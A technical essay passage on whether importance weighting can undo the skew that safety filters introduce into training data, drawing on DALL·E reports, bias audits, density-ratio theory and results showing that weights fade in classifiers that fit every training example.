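Very large weights might make a model more likely to copy its training images, because giving an image extra weight is much like adding copies of it. OpenAI's own example of reweighting is showing the model each dog image twice. In the same account, OpenAI reports that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images, and that all the images they reproduced had near-duplicates in the training data. It therefore removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI then tested a model with 50,000 prompts and found no copied images, but it does not say whether that model had been trained with reweighting.

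### DALL·E 2 in use and its successors

Later tests of DALL·E 2 cannot isolate the effect of reweighting, partly because OpenAI soon added another repair. In July 2022, it began applying a technique to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The technique works at the system level, separately from the weights on the training data.

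*Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit of three image generators by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, found that DALL·E 2 still produced the fewest women. The researchers requested portraits for 146 professions and used a captioning program to describe the results. Among captions that mentioned a gender, 20% mentioned women for DALL·E 2, compared with 38% and 33% for the other two generators, both versions of Stable Diffusion. Women made up 47% of workers in these professions, according to US labour statistics.

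The audit shows that bias remained in the product despite both repairs, but not that the reweighting failed. OpenAI had tried only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, and nobody outside the company could compare DALL·E 2 with a version trained on that data. Luccioni and colleagues also could not tell whether OpenAI's system was altering their prompts.

For the next model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualization. This enlarged the training set and, according to OpenAI, reduced the bias against generating women. The document does not mention reweighting.

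OpenAI's reports on DALL·E 3 also show how much the measured balance depends on the prompts. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the model tended by default to produce people who looked white, female and young, and that DALL·E 2 had similar biases. Yet in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), 86% of the people DALL·E 3 produced for prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" were male. The figure for GPT-4o's image generator was 79%, which OpenAI planned to improve partly by adding more diverse examples in a later stage of training. Results from a handful of prompts like "a ceo" are therefore weak evidence of the overall balance of a model's images.

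OpenAI's more recent image-model documents do not report similar reweighting. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers safeguards on prompts and finished images but not the filtering of training data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI used safety classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful content in the training data, but it mentions neither reweighting nor any effect of the filters on how often different groups appear. OpenAI may still reweight its data without reporting it.

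## What can weights recover from a filter, and what can they not?

Weights can restore how often a kind of item occurs in the training data, but not the content that the filter removed. The remaining items of each kind substitute for the removed ones, so how well this works depends on how closely the two groups resemble each other. If the filter removed every item of a kind, weights cannot restore that kind at all. Large weights also make training noisier, though the extra noise would be tiny for the C4 word list.

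### Why perfect weights change nothing

Most filters are hard filters: they apply a fixed threshold, so the retention probability $s(x)$ of any particular item is either 1 or 0. The importance weight is $\bar{s}/s(x)$, where $\bar{s}$ is the share of the dataset that survives, so for every surviving item

$$w(x) = \frac{\bar{s}}{1} = \bar{s}$$

All survivors get the same weight, so the weighting does not change the trained model. In the pets example, 37.5% of the photographs survive. The exact weight is 0.375 for every cat and every dog, and a generator trained with these weights would still produce two cats for every dog.

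The earlier weights of 0.75 and 1.5 did restore the balance, because they depended only on the species. A randomly chosen dog photograph had a 25% chance of passing the filter, even though the filter's rule determined whether each particular photograph passed.

This makes filters an odd case for density-ratio estimation, where researchers normally want the most accurate ratio they can get. Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2007), warn against estimating the two densities separately and dividing them, because densities are hard to estimate. Kimura and Hino describe several methods that estimate the ratio directly, for example by choosing weights that make averages over the training data match averages over the target. But after a hard filter, the more accurate the method, the closer its weights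 come to being the same for every example, which makes them useless. OpenAI kept its classifier weak for this reason. If a filter keeps 95% of images, a perfect version of that classifier would give every survivor a 48.7% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, and hence a weight of 0.95.

### Survivors as stand-ins

A useful weight has to depend on something coarser than the filter's own rule. If $s(k)$ is the share of items of kind $k$ that survive the filter, and $\bar{s}$ is the share of all items that survive, the weight for kind $k$ is $\bar{s}/s(k)$. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) derives weights of this form from Bayes' rule. When items fall into separate categories, the paper estimates $s(k)$ by counting the items of each kind before and after selection. For other data, it first groups similar items into clusters. A developer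 who has kept the removed items can do the same, without a classifier to estimate the ratio.

How far the weighted loss is from the target loss depends on the items the filter removed. Let $q(k)$ be the share of kind $k$ in the original data, and let $L_{\text{kept}}(k)$ and $L_{\text{removed}}(k)$ be a model's average losses on the kept and removed items of that kind. Then

$$\text{weighted loss} - \text{target loss} = \sum_k q(k)\,\big(1-s(k)\big)\,\big[L_{\text{kept}}(k) - L_{\text{removed}}(k)\big]$$

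The error is zero if the model does equally well on the kept and removed items of every kind. Otherwise it grows with the share removed. Suppose a model's average loss is 1 on all cats, 4 on the kept dogs and 6 on the removed dogs. Its average loss on the original photographs is 3.25. On the kept photographs, the plain average is 2 and the weighted average is 2.5, so weighting closes only 40% of the gap between the plain average and the original one.

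*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for estimating a model's performance on new data. If only the size of a subgroup has changed, restoring that size is enough, provided that the average loss is roughly constant within the subgroup and outside it. The paper also shows how matching an average can mislead. A dataset split between the values −1 and +1 has the same mean as one split between −2 and +2, but the two share no values. Similarly, OpenAI's weights could restore the word "woman" to its original frequency in captions while leaving pictures of businesswomen too rare.

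Dividing the data into finer kinds helps at first. Suppose 300 of the 500 dogs in the pets example have bared teeth, and the filter keeps 15 of them and 110 of the other 200. The table shows each kind's share of the total weight.

| Weights depend on | Cats (%) | Dogs with bared teeth (%) | Other dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 66.7 | 4.0 | 29.3 |
| Species | 50.0 | 6.0 | 44.0 |
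| Species and teeth | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| The filter's exact rule | 66.7 | 4.0 | 29.3 |
| *Original data* | *50.0* | *30.0* | *20.0* |

Weights that depend on species and teeth restore all three shares. Weights that also depend on every other feature the filter used restore none of them. The best choice of kinds is somewhere in between, and no formula can find it, because it depends on which differences between the kept and removed items matter to the developer. Even the weights in the third row assume that the 15 remaining dogs with bared teeth are typical, but the filter may have kept them because they were only yawning.

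A word list would cause the same problem. If it removes every page that contains certain sexual terms, the only sex education pages left are those that avoid the terms. Giving these pages extra weight would restore the right amount of sex education to the training data, but all of it would be in roundabout language.

### Kinds with no survivors

Importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that anything that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in the training data. Cortes and colleagues assume that every item had some chance of selection. If a filter removes every item of some kind, the formula gives $\bar{s}/0$, and there are no examples left to weight. A model might still learn something about the missing kind from related material, but reweighting cannot restore the missing examples.

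A hard filter always violates overlap at the level of single items, because the removed items had no chance of surviving. The exact importance weights average 1 over the training distribution if overlap is full; otherwise they average the share of the target that the training data still cover, which is 0.375 in the pets example. Coarse weights average 1 as long as at least one item of each kind survives, so a developer who checks only their average will miss the violation.

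Methods that match averages fail more visibly. Amoukou and colleagues look for the weights closest to equal that reproduce chosen averages of the target. Such weights exist only if the target's averages lie within the range that mixtures of the training examples can reach. If 5% of the original pages mention a subject and no surviving page does, every weighting gives 0%. The method then matches the closest averages it can reach.

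### Which distribution to aim for

A safety filter is supposed to violate overlap by removing all harmful material, so it's strange to use the unfiltered data as the target, as OpenAI did. But with that target, nobody has to judge which removed images were harmful. A developer could instead aim for the unfiltered data without the harmful part, or for a balance chosen on other grounds, such as equal numbers of men and women.

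These targets can require quite different weights. Suppose a dataset has 12,000 pictures of men and 8,000 of women, and a filter removes 6% of the pictures of men and 14% of those of women, which leaves 11,280 and 6,880. Suppose also that 120 of the removed pictures of men and 480 of the removed pictures of women really were harmful, and that the filter missed no harmful pictures.

| Target | Women's share (%) | Weight for women ÷ weight for men |
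|---|---|---|
| Filtered data, unchanged | 37.9 | 1.00 |
| Unfiltered data | 40.0 | 1.09 |
| Unfiltered data without the harmful part | 38.8 | 1.04 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 50.0 | 1.64 |

Reweighting toward the unfiltered data gives harmless pictures of women extra weight to replace harmful ones that the developer wanted to remove. More than half of the correction in this example makes up for those removed pictures. The extra weight keeps women from becoming rarer overall, but it makes them more common among harmless pictures than they were before filtering. It may also increase the weight of material close to the filter's threshold, which could reduce safety.

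Removing the harmful part from the target fits the purpose of a safety filter better, in my example and probably in most real cases, because it corrects only for the filter's mistakes. But the developer has to know how many removed items of each kind were harmless. The counts before and after filtering can't show whether a filter removed more pictures of women because it was biased or because more of those pictures were harmful. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that unlabelled data generally don't reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Most of the research it discusses deals with target data that are hard to label, but a developer who kept the removed items could have people label a random sample of each kind.

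Weighting the data to a chosen balance corrects for skew in the original collection as well as skew from the filter. Choosing the balance is a policy decision that can't be settled with statistics. Such a balance can also require the largest weights, as it does here and would for African American English in web text.

### What large weights cost

A weighted average depends heavily on the few examples with large weights, so it varies more from one sample to the next. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

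$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights for the 250 cats (0.75 each) and the 125 dogs (1.5 each) sum to 375, and their squares sum to 421.9. The effective sample size is 375² ÷ 421.9, or about 333, which is $0.89n$. Restoring the balance therefore reduces precision as much as losing 11% of the photographs would.

If the filter had kept only 1% of the dogs, 250 cats and 5 dogs would remain. Each dog photograph would need 50 times the weight of a cat photograph, and the 255 photographs would be about as informative as 20 equally weighted ones. The result would depend mostly on which five dogs the filter happened to keep.

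A small group can have this effect even in a huge dataset. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a million documents, and a filter keeps 1% of the group and 95% of the rest. Reweighting gives each of the group's 100 remaining documents a weight of about 94, which reduces the effective sample size from 940,600 to about 490,000. For anything that depends on that group alone, the effective sample size is still 100, because its documents all have the same weight.

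The measured skews are much milder. C4's word list implies a weight of about 1.5 for pages labelled as African American English. These make up less than 0.1% of the filtered pages, so correcting their share would reduce the effective sample size by only about 0.02%. For a filter like this, I would worry far more about whether the surviving pages resemble the removed ones.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), turn this intuition into guarantees. Their main quantity is the average squared weight over the training distribution, $d_2 = \mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, which in a large sample is about $n/n_{\text{eff}}$. Take a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, and let $M$ be the largest possible weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

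$$R \;\le\; \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the model's true average loss on the target and $\hat{R}_w$ is the weighted average on the training data. With $\delta = 0.05$, the two extra terms add up to 0.14 in the original pets example. With only five dogs they add up to 0.75, which leaves the guarantee almost worthless on a scale from 0 to 1.

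The paper also gives a lower bound on the error, so the problem does not come from a loose proof. Under certain conditions, there is at least a small fixed probability that the weighted loss of some model under consideration is wrong by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/4n}$, which is about 0.11 for the five dogs.

Weights can also have no upper limit when the training data are more concentrated than the target, as they might be after a filter trims the extremes. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri tested a simple classification task in which both distributions were mixtures of bell curves. When the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, the weighted classifier learned the task fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, its error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points. The average squared weight is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. When it is finite,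 the researchers can still prove that the weighted loss approaches the true loss, though their bound shrinks more slowly than the one for limited weights.

### Gentler weights

Developers can accept a partial correction in return for more precision. Kimura and Hino describe two common ways to do this. One is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which Choi and colleagues also tried for image generators. The other is to use a relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the target and the training data:

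$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{q(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,q(x)}$$

This weight never exceeds $1/\alpha$. A third option is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. The table shows all of these applied to the 250 cats and 5 dogs.

| Weights | Dog's weight ÷ cat's weight | Dogs' share of total weight (%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | 255 |
| Square root of full weights | 7.1 | 12 | 163 |
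| Relative, α = 0.1 | 13.8 | 22 | 85 |
| Clipped at 10 | 19.6 | 28 | 56 |
| Full | 50 | 50 | 20 |

Clipping makes most sense when the largest weights are probably estimation errors. In the bell-curve experiment, where the weights were exact, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri found that clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. When they instead sorted the weights into bands and replaced each weight with its band's average, the classifier needed fewer examples than with the exact weights. Weights for broad kinds of item have a similar advantage, because they average out differences within each kind.

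*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to ratios that are unknown and have no upper limit. The method first estimates the relative ratio, which is easier to estimate because it has an upper limit, then clips that estimate and converts it back into an ordinary density ratio. The paper proves that the resulting weights lead to nearly optimal predictions under certain conditions, including that very large weights are rare enough and that the unlabelled data used to estimate the ratio grow fast enough relative to the labelled data. This could help when a kind of item has a tiny chance of surviving the filter, but not when the chance is zero, because the density ratio then doesn't exist.

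*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variation in the weights by ignoring differences between inputs that are irrelevant to the label. If a filter happened to remove more photographs with dark backgrounds, exact weights would vary with the background and add noise, even if the background had no bearing on whether the animal was a cat or a dog. Their method first learns a short numerical description of each input that keeps the information needed to predict its label. It then estimates the weights from that description and trains a classifier with them.

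The gain can be large because ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. In the paper's bounds, for functions of a certain smoothness, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data with ten dimensions and 16 times as much with two. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. But if the description leaves out something relevant, the weights don't fully correct the shift.

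OpenAI's approach looks similar, since its classifier worked from CLIP's numerical description of each image. But the theory of Jiao and colleagues is about classifiers, where the label determines which features are relevant. An image generator has to learn backgrounds too, so its developer has no equivalent way to decide which features to ignore.

### When a model needs no weights

Even accurate weights can be unnecessary. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied covariate shift, where only the frequencies of the inputs change. Equal weights are best when the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters exactly reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. When the model is misspecified, the density ratios are the best weights once there is enough data. For moderate sample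 sizes the best weights lie in between, and Shimodaira chooses them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

Suppose a model has to predict an animal's height, cats average 25 cm and dogs 55 cm, and the filter ignores height. A model that can give only one answer for all animals is misspecified. Trained on the filtered photographs, it predicts 35 cm, while the best single answer for the original mixture is 40 cm. The weights correct its prediction to 40 cm. A model with a separate answer for each species learns 25 and 55 cm with or without the weights, because multiplying the loss on every dog by the same number doesn't change the average height of dogs.

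The general argument is short. For a model that predicts probabilities, Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, compares the true parameters $\theta^*$ with any others $\theta$ at a single input $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is never negative. The true parameters are therefore at least as good as any others at every input, no matter how often each input occurs, so weights can only affect how precisely the model estimates those parameters.

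Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work out the compromise for a simple regression. Two groups have the same slopes but different baselines, and the model has only one baseline for both. If one group makes up a share $p_{\text{tr}}$ of the training data and $p_{\text{te}}$ of the target, its best share of the total weight is approximately

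$$p^* = \frac{A\,p_{\text{te}} + B\,p_{\text{tr}}}{A+B}, \qquad A = n\,\Delta^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}}), \qquad B = (d+1)\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the baselines, $d$ is the number of input features and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the example of 375 pets with nine features, dogs make up a third of the training data and half of the target. If the baselines differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the best share for dogs is 48%, close to the full correction. If they differ by a fifth of that, the best share is 37.5%, and correcting beyond that would do more harm than good. If they don't differ, the model is well specified and equal weights are best.

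*Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the case against weights. It proves that, for a broad class of well-specified models with enough data, no method can beat unweighted training by more than a constant factor, even if the density ratio has no upper limit. Its bound on the error of weighted training is at least as large as its bound for unweighted training. It also shows that when the model is misspecified, unweighted training can settle on the wrong answer, however much data it has.

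Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. That would make weights unnecessary for many of them, but the argument has gaps. Their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, whereas the loss of a model that can fit every training example usually has many. They also cite work on flexible kernel methods in which unweighted training was not optimal. According to Kimura and Hino, Gogolashvili and colleagues showed in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) that even models without a fixed number of parameters can need weights if they are misspecified.

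For generators there is a more basic objection, because a safety filter usually doesn't cause covariate shift in their training data. An image generator trained on captioned pictures has the caption as its input and the picture as its output. OpenAI's filters examined the pictures. If they removed more pictures of female CEOs than of male ones, they changed which pictures go with the caption "a ceo", and even a perfectly specified generator would learn the changed relation. Language models face the same problem, because they learn to predict each word from the ones before it, while a filter that scores whole documents also uses the later words. Developers of generators therefore can't conclude from Shimodaira's result that a better model will make weights unnecessary.

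## Do weights still matter once a classifier fits every training example?

Weights matter early in training, but their effect fades if training continues long after the classifier has fitted every example. In experiments with photographs of cats and dogs, networks ended up making similar predictions even when one species had 256 times the weight of the other. Proofs for linear classifiers explain this by showing that the final boundary depends on where the training examples lie, not on their weights. However, the fading can be very slow, and the proofs cover few networks as they are trained in practice.

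### Extreme weights on cats and dogs

Byrd and Lipton trained small convolutional networks, a standard design for recognizing images, on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny labelled photographs. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starting points. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

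Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect, and all the networks classified 80% to 85% of the test images correctly.

Two networks can label the same number of images as dogs without choosing the same images, so Byrd and Lipton also compared the labels image by image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starting points, the average agreement was 78%. Changing the weighting therefore seems to have made no more difference than changing the starting point. The comparison is rough because the 82% figure is based on a majority vote among the nine networks with each weighting, which removes some of the random variation.

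Another of their tests is closer to repairing a filtered dataset. They deleted some of the training images of one species and reduced the weight of the other species by the same factor, which is the standard correction in classical statistics. The trained networks still assigned too many test images to the more common species.

The weights' effect began to fade long after the networks had classified every training image correctly, as the shares of images they labelled as dogs started to converge. Networks with more extreme weights converged more slowly. Some networks needed up to 200 epochs before their test accuracy settled, whereas an earlier study that used weights on CIFAR-10 had trained for 10 epochs.

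Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. The weights would therefore still have an effect after the usual amount of training.

A small replication supports the main result. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, trained a similar network on the same cat and dog images with weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, the networks labelled half of the cat and dog test images as dogs, whatever their weights. Vo also trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on points arranged in two interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. The weights affected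 the final boundary of the linear classifier but not that of the neural network, which separated the crescents completely. Both models had the same data, so the difference comes from whether the model still makes errors.

### Label noise, penalties and other variations

The weights may have had no effect on the cat and dog classifier because almost every photograph clearly shows one species or the other, so the right answer is the same whatever the weights are. To address this objection, Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment after flipping the labels of 5% of the training images of each species.

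Even with the flipped labels, the weights had little effect on the share of test images that the trained networks labelled as dogs. They should have mattered a great deal. A photograph of a cat now has a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog". If mistakes on images labelled "dog" count 256 times as much as other mistakes, the best policy is to call every image a dog, because 0.05 × 256 = 12.8 is larger than 0.95. The same is true for any weight above 19. The weights had little effect because the networks had fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones, which again left no training errors to trade off against each other.

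The table summarizes this and other variations on the experiment.

| Variation | Did the weights still affect predictions after long training? |
|---|---|
| 5% of labels flipped | Hardly |
| Adam, a different training algorithm | No |
| Dropout | No |
| L2 penalty | Partly |
| Residual network with batch normalization | Partly |
| Residual network without batch normalization | No |

An L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect but dropout did not, although developers often treat the two as interchangeable ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Byrd and Lipton had expected this difference, because their explanation depends on the parameters growing very large. The L2 penalty discourages large parameters by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, in this case half of them,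 which does not prevent the parameters from growing.

Batch normalization, which rescales the values that pass between a network's layers, also preserved some of the effect of reweighting, but the researchers could not explain why. Batch normalization limits the size of parameters in most layers, yet these networks still ended up with large parameters in the last layer.

Byrd and Lipton do not recommend the L2 penalty as a repair. With the penalty, the weights' effect on the model depends on the penalty's strength, which has no obvious connection to the imbalance the developer wants to correct. Vo provides a little evidence for this concern. The penalty made networks respond to weights when the training data were balanced, but when one species was rarer, weights combined with the same penalty did not correct the imbalance.

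### Why the boundary ends up in the same place

If the loss is 0 for every right answer, all classifiers that fit the training data have the same training loss. Most classification networks are instead trained to minimize the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. Let $m$ be a classifier's score on an example, which is positive if its answer is right and larger if it is more confident in the right answer. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large and never reaches zero.

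Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its parameters lowers the loss by doubling every score, without changing any prediction. The parameters therefore keep growing as long as training continues, and only their direction determines how the classifier labels new examples.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what that direction is. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that a flat boundary can put every training example on the correct side. The classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. After $t$ steps, the parameters are

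$$\theta(t) = \hat{\theta}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, and for almost all datasets it stays below a fixed limit. Over time the first term dominates, so the boundary approaches the maximum-margin one from any starting point.

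This happens because the loss falls steeply as the score rises. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with a score of 20. As the scores grow, nearly all of the loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, known as the support vectors, so gradient descent adjusts the boundary almost entirely for them.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for why weights cannot change the result. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The two extra copies lie where the original does, so the distance from the boundary to the nearest point is unchanged, and so is the maximum-margin classifier. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues also applies to the dataset with copies.

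For weights that are not whole numbers, it helps to move the weight into the exponent:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

An example with weight $w$ has the same loss as an unweighted example whose score is lower by $\ln w$. A weight of 256 lowers the score by only 5.5, and the weight of about 1.5 that C4's word list implies for pages labelled as African American English would lower it by 0.4. These offsets stay fixed while the scores grow without limit, so they affect the direction of the parameters less and less.

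Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the weighted classifier approaches the same maximum-margin direction $\theta^*$ for any fixed weights between $1/M$ and $M$. Up to a constant factor, its distance from that direction after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the weights, scaled to sum to 1, with $p^*$, the share that each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution. Examples far from the boundary contribute nothing. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change the speed of convergence but not the solution reached. Convergence is faster if the largest weights are on examples near the boundary. A developer who upweights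 a group that a filter made rarer has no particular reason to expect faster convergence, because the group's examples may be at any distance from the boundary.

Xu and colleagues also studied data that no flat boundary can separate. They split such data into a separable part and a remainder, and proved that the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the remainder. This is consistent with Vo's result for a linear classifier on the crescents.

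### Two training points

A dataset with two points shows how slowly the weights lose their effect. Suppose it contains one dog with input (1, 0) and label +1, and one cat with input (0, −1) and label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). On these signed inputs, a linear classifier with parameters $(a, b)$ scores $a$ for the dog and $b$ for the cat, and it classifies both correctly when $a$ and $b$ are positive.

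Let the dog have weight 1 and the cat weight 8, and use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like the logistic loss when scores are large. The total loss is

$$L(a,b) = e^{-a} + 8e^{-b}$$

With very small steps, gradient descent changes the parameters at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = e^{-a}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 8e^{-b}$$

If both parameters start at zero, the solution is

$$a = \ln(1+t), \qquad b = \ln(1+8t)$$

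The boundary depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. The maximum-margin classifier's boundary is equally far from both points, so its ratio is 1.

| Training time $t$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b \div a$ | Total weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 3.2 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 6.69 | 1.45 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.29 | 1.23 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 15.89 | 1.15 | 0.000002 |

The gap between $b$ and $a$ soon settles at about ln 8, or 2.08. Their ratio falls towards 1 only because both keep growing. With equal weights, $a$ and $b$ would have been equal from the start.

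For some new inputs, the weights change the prediction only temporarily. The input (3, −2) has a score of $3a - 2b$, which is negative while the ratio is above 1.5. The weighted classifier therefore classifies it as a cat until $t$ reaches about 61 and as a dog after that. The classifier with equal weights classifies it as a dog throughout.

At $t$ = 100 the loss is almost zero, but the ratio is still 45% above its final value, and it would not come within 5% until $t$ reached about a billion billion. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, while for almost every dataset the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Weights that have no effect in the limit can therefore still have a noticeable effect on a classifier after a million steps.

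### Why extra weight cannot replace missing examples

The maximum-margin boundary ignores repeated examples, but it does depend on how many different examples each class has. Suppose every photograph consists of a part that it shares with its species and a part of its own. Let the shared part have a squared length of 1 and the individual part a squared length of 100, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The maximum-margin classifier then gives every training photograph a score of exactly 1. It gives a new photograph a score of

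$$\frac{n_k}{n_k + 100}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of different training photographs of its species. With 250 cats and 125 dogs, new cats score 0.71 and new dogs 0.56. With 250 cats and only 5 dogs, new cats still score 0.71 but new dogs score 0.05, so a small disturbance could turn a dog into a cat. Giving each of the five dogs 50 times the weight would leave that score at 0.05. Adding 245 different dogs would raise it to 0.71.

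Wang and colleagues studied a setting in which the examples of each class cluster around a central point, there are many more features than examples, and one class is much rarer than the other in training but equally common in the test data. They proved that the maximum-margin classifier then gets at least one in eight test cases wrong. Weighting the usual losses cannot help because it leads to the same classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of these losses rather than the size of the model, and they propose a different loss.

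### Squared loss and changing weights

The argument about margins applies to losses that never reach zero. The squared loss, often used to predict numbers, does reach zero, and the parameters settle at a definite point. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that weights lose their effect with this loss too, for a different reason.

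They consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples, where no example's input is a combination of the others. If $q_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,x_i\,\big(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i\big)$$

Each step adds some multiple of each input $x_i$ to the parameters, and the weights change only the size of those multiples. The total change from the starting point must therefore lie in the span of the inputs, the set of all their linear combinations. Many parameter settings fit the data exactly, but only one differs from the starting point by a member of that span. If the training loss goes to zero, the model must end up at that setting, whatever the weights.

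Suppose a model with three parameters has to predict 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 2 for the input (0, 1, 1). For any number $c$, the parameters $(1-c,\ 2-c,\ c)$ fit both examples exactly. If training starts from zero, the parameters are always a multiple of the first input plus a multiple of the second, so the third parameter equals the sum of the other two. Only $c = 1$ satisfies this, giving the parameters (0, 1, 1). Giving one example 1,000 times the weight of the other would change the parameters' path during training but not their final values.

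This argument can also apply when the weights change during training. Zhai and colleagues call all methods that minimize a weighted loss "generalized reweighting". This includes methods that adjust the weights at every step, such as Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses. If the weights converge to positive values and the steps are small enough, the training loss goes to zero and the model ends up the same as if it had been trained with equal weights. Similarly, they proved that linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss approach the maximum-margin direction even if the weights change during training.

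They demonstrated the result for the squared loss on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters in three ways: with equal weights, with importance weights that balanced the two digits, and with Group DRO. The training loss went to zero each time, and the differences between the three sets of parameters also shrank to zero.

Xu and colleagues tried another kind of changing weight, which a second model learned while the classifier trained. In their small experiments, the weights at first tended to be larger for examples near the boundary. As training continued, they drifted towards the same value for every example.

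### From linear models to wide networks

Zhai and colleagues extended the result for the squared loss to very wide neural networks, which have many units in each layer. Each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The inputs of that linear model are numbers describing how the network's output at the start of training responds to a small change in each parameter. The argument about spans then applies to these numbers instead of the original inputs.

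The match is only approximate for a network of finite width. If a weighted and an unweighted network start from the same parameters, the theorem limits the final difference between their predictions to a multiple of $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of units per layer. Halving this limit requires a network 16 times as wide, although the researchers say they can prove a stronger version that requires a little more than four times the width.

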